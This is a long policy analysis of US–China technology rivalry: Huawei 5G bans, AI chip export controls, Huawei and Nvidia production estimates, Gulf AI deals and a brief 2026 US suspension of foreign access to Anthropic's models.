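Britain reversed its policy on Huawei after the United States backed its warnings with tighter sanctions. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, had warned that countries using Huawei could lose intelligence sharing and military ties with the United States, but Britain still allowed the company a limited role in early 2020. That May, the United States tightened its sanctions to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain then carried out a new security review, and in July the government ordered operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and remove what they had by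 the end of 2027. The sanctions had made Huawei a less reliable supplier, which gave Britain a practical reason to drop it. The China Story's *The global contest for 5G escalates* notes that distrust of China was also growing across Europe, so the sanctions were probably not the only cause.

Cost probably explains many of the remaining choices, especially in poorer countries. Smaller economies and states with smaller military budgets were more likely to accept Huawei. Christie and colleagues suggest that stronger states can better withstand Chinese retaliation, but cheap equipment and easy credit would produce the same pattern, and the study measures neither.

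### The cost of leaving

Barr's argument about switching costs has proved more accurate than his forecast of dominance. In 2020 the Spanish company Telefónica told the American official running the campaign that its networks in Brazil and Germany would soon be free of Chinese equipment. Five years later, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, Telefónica was still a large Huawei customer in both countries, as were Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone in their own markets. Börje Ekholm, Ericsson's chief executive, told analysts in July 2025 that replacing Chinese equipment in Europe was "not an opportunity".

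In January 2026 the European Commission proposed giving operators three years to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers. According to *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026), a report commissioned by seven operator groups put the cost at €30–40 billion, about three times the Commission's figure. Much of the gap arises because the Commission counted only mobile networks. For mobile networks alone, the operators estimated €16–22 billion and the Commission €10–13 billion. The operators have an interest in a high figure, and some of the equipment would need replacing anyway.

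Seventeen European telecoms chiefs opposed the plan in September (Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026)). The Austrian operator Drei told Chinese state media that a large replacement would take years and cost several hundred million euros because it has several thousand mobile sites (Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026)). Member governments asked for a more flexible deadline (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). These costs are serious and much higher than those of changing an AI model, but they are mainly a reason to remove equipment slowly, and Britain and Germany both chose long deadlines.

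### Did Huawei's customers move towards Beijing?

No state has clearly changed sides because it used Huawei equipment. The full-use group of 2021 included the Philippines and Thailand, both American treaty allies, as well as Kuwait and Qatar, which host important American bases. In 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases because of its dispute with China in the South China Sea, even though its phone networks used Chinese equipment. Hungary was friendly to Beijing, but its government had sought closer ties with China years before anyone built a 5G network.

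The Solomon Islands realigned toward China before it announced a Chinese loan for Huawei phone towers in August 2022. Its government had switched recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019 and signed a security pact with Beijing in April 2022.

Huawei equipment has caused friction with Washington. In December 2021 the United Arab Emirates suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters, partly because of conditions meant to protect the aircraft from Chinese spying, including spying through Huawei's network. But the UAE continued to host American forces.

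The best evidence of China's political leverage comes from Europe. In early December 2026, European Union governments reportedly dropped a plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, adds that the governments kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment. China could retaliate against European exporters even if Europe had no Huawei equipment, so this leverage comes mostly from trade in general.

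Barr's most serious warning, that China could shut a country off, remains untested. China has not publicly threatened to disable a customer's phone network, but it has not fought a war with a country that depends on Chinese equipment. The United States has given the clearest demonstration of such power in telecoms. In April 2018 it barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which had violated a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations, and it resumed them only after the United States lifted the ban in July.

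## AI chips, 2022 to 2026: two opposite cascade forecasts about export controls

In October 2022 the United States applied the power it had used against ZTE to a whole field of technology, barring sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Americans have since argued about the decision with two contradictory cascade predictions. Supporters of the controls predict that selling chips will let China catch up in AI and then supply it to other countries. Opponents predict that refusing to sell will give Huawei, which also makes the Ascend AI chips, the Chinese market and then much of the world market.

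### Two chains with the same ending

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a full version of the catch-up forecast. McGuire predicts that if Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, sold China three million of its H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could use it to build some of the world's largest data centres and close the gap with American models. They could also build data centres abroad that competed with American ones for the first time.

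Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made the ceded-market forecast for years. In April 2026 he said that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had argued in July 2025 that if Nvidia sold weaker chips in China, Huawei could not use a captive home market to grow and then compete globally. Huang had a financial interest in this argument, since by McGuire's figures Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls.

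| Step | Catch-up forecast | Ceded-market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | American companies sell China many powerful chips | Washington refuses to sell them |
| 2 | Chinese companies train models as good as American ones | Chinese buyers turn to Huawei |
| 3 | They have enough chips left to build data centres abroad | Sales and users' feedback improve Huawei's chips and software |
| 4 | Foreign customers choose those data centres | Huawei makes enough chips to export |
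| 5 | China gains the influence that America had | Foreign buyers choose Huawei, and its technology becomes the standard |

Both forecasts end with Chinese AI equipment in much of the world, and both require China to have chips to spare, which it buys in the catch-up forecast and makes in the ceded-market forecast. A chip shortage in China is therefore evidence against both. Both could also be partly right, since chip sales to China would help Chinese AI companies within months, while lost sales would help Huawei over many years.

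### From the 2022 ban to the 2026 rule on remote access

The October 2022 rules barred exports to China of Nvidia's A100 chip and anything as capable. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* lists their first aim as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries by cutting off high-end chips. The rules also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and those restrictions turned out to matter at least as much.

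The 2022 ban covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection between chips and sold China versions that were otherwise much the same. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that officials put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. New rules in October 2023 stopped those sales. Rhodium Group's *All In* called the new rules "a big bet" that foreign partners would eventually go along with them and that American innovation would outpace Chinese substitutes.

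In December 2024 the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the same package added 140 companies and other organizations to a trade blacklist. The package also exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls, a looser arrangement than CoCom.

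#### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps equal to roughly 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, though companies that met security conditions could buy more.
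- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing.

The middle tier was meant to let buyers align with the United States while preventing them from passing chips on to China. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the government promised a replacement but left companies unsure which parts still applied. The government formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026.

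#### Chips that Washington would sell and Beijing would not take

Nvidia had meanwhile designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the limits on sales to China. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the chip. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power. The chips would pass through the United States, where the government would collect a 25% tariff.

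Few H200s reached China for months. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The delay was partly due to American bureaucracy, although Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. It was also due to China, which was approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

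Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter. On 17 November it told investors that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, about 3% of the three million in McGuire's scenario. The catch-up forecast remains largely untested because the large sale that would start the predicted chain of events never took place.

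#### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this remote access the path of least resistance around the controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster explain that exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parent companies. The threshold is the processing power of about 760 H100s, which is tiny for a modern AI data centre. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

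The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them to China. American-owned customers in those countries are exempt. The rule covers American chips anywhere in the world, even inside foreign-made equipment. European governments defied controls with similar reach in 1982.

The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said in the same announcement that it remained committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" (BIS, 2026). The rule and this commitment reflect the two aims that Kratsios described in 2025. The bureau is now relying on data-centre operators to tell customers apart.

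In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which addresses the same problem. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department regulate cloud access to controlled chips, a power many people think it lacks. The November rule avoids that legal question by controlling the chips according to their use.

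In early December 2026 Nvidia is therefore selling China none of the H200s that Washington had agreed to license, and Chinese companies are losing much of their access to American chips abroad.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated how much computing power each company's chips would add in 2026, measured in H100 equivalents.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
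|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total power in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average power of a 2026 chip (H100 = 1) | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about a seventh as powerful, so their total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. These are estimates, and the share could be as high as 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the computing power of an Nvidia H100.

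The immediate bottleneck is memory. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expects 750,000 to use slower memory that suits fewer tasks, 430,000 to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 to use newly smuggled memory. It expects only 240,000 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

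Huawei's progress has still surprised some sceptics. In late 2025, McGuire treated production of 800,000 chips that year as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. In September 2026, Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips. Somala and Bye (2026) took this schedule into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still expected Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030, because Nvidia keeps improving too.

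Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, assuming the Huawei chip costs $20,000. The two may be equal on memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more when a company is running a finished model. Huawei could therefore offer some foreign customers a reasonable deal if it had chips to sell them.

Huawei has so far had very few foreign buyers for its AI chips. The Straits Times reported in mid-September 2026, in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, that the company was exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. Days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put its global plans aside. For now, the ceded-market forecast has failed at this link in the cascade.

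The earlier link in this forecast has largely come true. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In the autumn, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (HardverFokusz.hu, *Huawei*, 2026), though Huawei cautioned that Nvidia's share there is hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Huawei reportedly expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*).

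#### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest Chinese AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it could run about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, used the count to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many chips that power would run. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the world's largest.

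Electricity and buildings are not the main constraint. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, against 56 in the United States. That is 43% of the American level, whereas Huawei's output is only 4% of Nvidia's.

Horinger also relies on foreign parts more than it appears to. Most of its chips are Ascend 910Cs, and when investigators took a 910C apart, they found a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The 950, which relies much more on Chinese factories, is less powerful than the 910C. This is good evidence that the controls on chipmaking machines are working, and that Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to what China can make alone.

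#### DeepSeek and the Ascend chips

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors in January 2025, tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Running a trained model is easier. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the plan will probably take time. The finished site would have about the same computing power as Horinger.

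DeepSeek's experience supports the third step of the ceded-market forecast. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in it, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies could do the same for Huawei. This process has only begun, and Huawei's software is still years behind. Chinese companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

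China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI calculated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gap is probably wider.

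China's main chipmaker, Huawei, produces 4% as much as Nvidia, so China should be much further behind in AI if computing power decided everything. One explanation is that Chinese AI developers have also used many chips that Huawei did not make. They bought Nvidia chips legally before each new rule, rented them abroad and obtained others illegally. Another is that a follower needs less computing power than a leader, because it can learn from published research and the leader's products. DeepSeek also found ways to train good models cheaply.

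Chinese developers nearly closed the gap in models without three million H200s, which weakens the catch-up forecast. But this does not show that chips are unimportant. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint. Companies also need chips to serve customers after training a model, and serving customers worldwide takes far more chips than training a model to match competitors' test scores.

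### Smuggling and copying

Intermediaries smuggle chips into China by buying them in a third country, often through companies that hide the real customer, and sending them on. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in during 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. If the 2024 chips were mostly as powerful as an H100, the middle estimate exceeds Horinger's entire capacity. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025.

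Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. Smuggling may not explain all of this. An export lawyer quoted in the same report thinks some of the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

Huawei also depends on smuggled memory, but Epoch AI doubts that more of it could close the gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at an implausible cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

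Developers can copy a stronger model's abilities without access to its files by sending it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Many companies legitimately distill their own models, but American companies forbid rivals to distill theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls, reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The count does not show how much the companies' models improved as a result.

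Chip controls do little to stop distillation, which needs only an internet connection and an account. Distillation probably helps Chinese companies stay close behind the leader more than it helps them overtake it, since a distilled model is trained on the outputs of one that already exists.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chips long before 2022. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 called for replacing foreign technology. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. Opponents of the controls therefore cannot claim that China got the idea from the controls.

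The controls changed what Chinese companies wanted to buy. In 2022 and 2023, while Nvidia could still sell them slightly slowed chips, they bought those rather than Huawei's. DeepSeek trained the model behind its breakthrough on about 2,000 of these Nvidia chips. This supports one step in each forecast. Legal sales helped a Chinese company come close to the best American models, and Chinese customers preferred Nvidia when they had the choice.

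By 2025 Beijing was making much of that choice for them. McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to win approval for better chips. That was reasonable at the time, and Washington did approve a much better chip, the H200, but Beijing then turned away most of those too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted by Technopolis News, thinks that China's leaders care more about securing customers for domestic chipmakers than about getting superior chips from the United States. By 2026 an American offer to sell was no longer enough to win back the market, which undermines the policy Huang and Sacks recommended.

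Opponents can reply that the controls caused this determination. A Chinese official who watched Washington ban one chip after another, then stop H20 sales and allow them again within three months, had good reason not to rely on Nvidia. This argument is plausible, and American satellite makers lost customers in a similar way under strict controls after 1998.

The controls on chips and the controls on chipmaking machines probably had opposite effects. The ban on chips gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia, but the restrictions on machines and memory kept it from making enough chips for them. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that domestic chips still could not fully replace H200s. The restrictions on machines and memory have had the stronger effect so far. Huawei's low output is therefore weak evidence for the ban on chip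 sales, because Huawei would be short of machines and memory whether or not Nvidia sold chips in China.

### The best case for each side and the missing comparison

The case for the controls rests on how much computing power they deny China. Three million H200s would have given China more than three times the computing power that Huawei is producing in 2026. Chinese companies have the engineers, electricity and customers they need, so chips are the input they most obviously lack, and the United States can still withhold them. In late 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large cluster of AI chips outside China. American companies have had years to win foreign customers without Chinese competition.

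The case against the controls concerns the longer term. The memory shortage is temporary, and Chinese manufacturers are expanding fast. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would fill about 150 to 220 data centres the size of today's Horinger, and a small part of it would be enough for many governments. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei could equip other countries without matching it. By then Huawei would also have a large home market, and China's best AI companies would have spent years improving its software. Nvidia's presence in China might have prevented all of this.

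The November rule could make this happen sooner. Technopolis News reports that Nvidia risks losing customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Data centres in those countries that want to keep their Chinese tenants now have a reason to look for non-American chips. Huawei has almost none to sell them in 2026, but it may have more in 2029.

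Neither side can know what would have happened if China had been free to buy American chips after 2022. Its AI companies might have drawn level with the American ones, or they might have stayed a few months behind while Huawei sold them little. Electric cars and high-speed trains offer a rough comparison. China built up its own makers of both without a foreign embargo forcing it to, which suggests that it would have backed Huawei's chips anyway. But chipmaking, unlike making cars and trains, depends on a few types of foreign machine that other governments can withhold. Better evidence would be the purchasing plans that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance made before October 2022, which would show how many Nvidia chips they meant to buy, and Beijing's internal discussions of the H20 and H200, which would show whether officials would have turned those chips down without the controls.

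## American and Chinese AI abroad, 2025 and 2026: are allies and buyers lining up?

Huawei has almost no AI chips to export, so a government that wants a large AI data centre in 2026 has to buy American chips. It has far more choice among models, because Chinese companies give many of theirs away. A country can therefore depend on the United States for hardware while its programmers build on Chinese models.

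### What Washington offers and asks

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program (*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Federal Register, 2025). Groups of companies propose packages that cover every layer of the technology: chips and servers, data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care and farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and explains who will build, own and run the data centres. The government selects packages and supports them with loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. The AI Action Plan requires deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" (quoted in IAPS's explainer *Promoting the Stack*).

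The order does not require foreign buyers to promise to avoid Chinese products. But a country that wants only chips from the United States will be offered American models and applications too. If it accepts the whole package, mixing suppliers later will be harder.

Pax Silica, a partnership led by the State Department, covers the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and factories. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, agreeing to strengthen these supply chains and coordinate their economic security. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Thirty-five countries have signed a separate statement on AI that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*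 (2026).

The group grew from seven members to 25 in eight months. Ten countries signed in a single week in June, around a summit in Washington. One project announced there was Pax Pass, a scheme for members that ship AI goods through Panama (The National, 2026). The number of signatures is weak evidence of alignment, and so of a cascade, because a government can join for benefits like these without giving up a Chinese supplier. The Gulf deals are better evidence because Washington asked for a substantial concession in them.

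### G42 and the price of American chips

In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of power, about a fifth of China's total data-centre capacity. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, heads the consortium building it, with American partners.

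G42 had been a Huawei customer, and American officials disagreed about whether to trust it. CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) describes a faction, led by then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, that believed the United States had to share AI technology with foreign partners to keep China from dominating the field. The article supports this view, arguing that "rolling the dice" on partnerships like Microsoft's with G42 could be critical to American dominance.

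The table lists what G42 and the UAE have conceded since then, based mainly on The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

| Date | What G42 or the UAE did | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Removed Huawei equipment and gave Microsoft a board seat and audit rights | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
| November 2025 | Accepted American security and reporting requirements | Approval for chips equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s |
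| February 2026 | Agreed to a system that would let American officials check who uses its data centres | Continued access to chips |
| July 2026 | Had supported the United States in that year's war with Iran | Chips without a licence until April 2027 |

Plans for the monitoring system may be less advanced than they sound. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build it. But in a statement on a late-March meeting, the department described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

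The July 2026 permission requires G42 and its affiliate Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) lists eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, that can bring chips into the UAE without that deadline. G42's executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites.

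This is bandwagoning for gain, and it is unusually good evidence that a technological lead can change a partner's behaviour. In 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying F-35 fighters, partly over American worries about Huawei's role in its phone network. Three years later its main AI company, G42, gave up Huawei equipment to get closer to American AI. Replacing some of one company's equipment was easier than rebuilding a national phone network, but G42 also had no real alternative to American chips. The UAE's agreement with the United States allows it up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. If each is as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, that is nearly two million H100 equivalents, more than twice what Huawei will make for all its customers that year.

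Fear of Iran also drew the UAE towards Washington. American forces had used bases in the country for decades before AI chips were in demand, and the Commerce Department cited the UAE's military cooperation as a reason for the July rule. A poorer country with no dangerous neighbour might have conceded less and received less in return.

In November 2025, the US approved the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, as for the UAE's G42. Both had to meet the same "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The two countries are rivals, so each had a reason to match the other, and one deal could plausibly have led to the other. But both also wanted the chips for their own reasons, and Washington approved the two sales together.

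### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department and applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. One of the models, Mythos 5, can find and exploit software flaws and was available only to selected organisations. The other, Fable 5, was the public version, with strong safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

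The government did not publish the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access, which amounted to a ban until the Commerce Department granted one. The department relied partly on a rule against helping military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used that rule before to require a licence for every foreigner.

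Officials acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether open-weight models that anyone could still download had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which he said was not required, according to S&P Global (2026).

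On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, from the restriction on Mythos. It withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Global access to Fable returned the next day.

#### How partners responded

Membership of Pax Silica did not protect countries from the US export controls on Anthropic. Britain, a founding signatory, asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). NATO also lost its access to Mythos. The European Union opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could not restore the service itself. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory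 against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

The Commission also treated the episode as further proof that Europe needs digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology its governments and companies rely on. Politicians who agree on little else made the same argument. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of France's centrist governing party, alongside Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders of the French and Dutch far right. Many in France wanted more support for the French AI developer Mistral. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the order a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

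Europe cannot act on this quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* points out that Europe's AI companies have fallen behind and that it lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them. The EU began by asking for the American models back. A short interruption can still have a lasting effect. American conditions on launching the Symphonie satellite strengthened the case for a European rocket in the 1970s, although Ariane did not fly until 1979.

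The UAE was more guarded. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said it was "too early to tell" how such decisions would affect the spread of American technology, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. He said his country's goal was "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". Helberg, by contrast, dismissed digital sovereignty as "backward and counterproductive".

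The directive did not stop governments from aligning with Washington. Pax Silica's ten new members joined less than two weeks later, while both models were still unavailable abroad. But the directive denied foreign customers the uninterrupted access that Smith had told the Senate they need, and it withheld Anthropic's own products from the friendly countries that Amodei had proposed to reward with a share of AI's benefits. Kessler then told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models, so foreign buyers have reason to expect that they could lose access again.

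### Who uses Chinese models

Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Axios, expects the directive to make much of the world prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Emily Weinstein, another former Commerce official, fears a "Huawei model on steroids", in which China supplies poorer countries with models and the infrastructure to run them, free or at very low prices. China can supply models on those terms, but it will struggle to supply the infrastructure while Huawei cannot meet demand at home.

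Chinese models had many foreign users before the directive. In January 2026 Microsoft published estimates of DeepSeek's share of chatbot use in different countries. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main online library of open models, counted downloads over the year to August 2025. OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many companies' models, measured its traffic over roughly the same period.

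| Type of user | What the figure covers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users in Belarus | DeepSeek only | 56% |
| Chatbot users in Cuba | DeepSeek only | 49% |
| Chatbot users in Russia | DeepSeek only | 43% |
| Developers choosing open models | Downloads from Hugging Face | 17%, against 16% for American models |
| Developers using OpenRouter | Traffic to Chinese open-weight models | About 13% on average, nearly 30% in some weeks |

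The three countries at the top of the table are poor evidence that buyers prefer China, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of them. Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times higher than in other regions, but price explains this better than a preference for China does. Microsoft has an interest in showing that China is gaining ground, because it sells competing services.

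The developers' figures are more revealing, since most of these users could have chosen American models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* lists the main attractions of the Chinese models as near-leading ability at a fraction of the cost, the freedom to adapt them, and the certainty that nobody can revoke access to a copy on the user's own machines. Many companies now reserve expensive American models for hard tasks and use cheap open models for routine work.

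Some of these companies are American. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, with Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record. The chairs consider it a security risk and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Their worry about hidden flaws may be justified, but Airbnb's use of a Chinese model is weak evidence that it has sided with Beijing. These companies operate in the leading state, under its laws, and can buy its best models. If they use Chinese models because the models are cheap and good enough, a company in Nairobi or Jakarta may be doing the same, and its choice is equally weak evidence of its government's loyalties.

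Close partners of the United States also build on Chinese models. In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen that ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. G42 had already removed its Chinese hardware by then. In November, Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model that was also based on Qwen. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration weeks later.

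### What it would cost to leave

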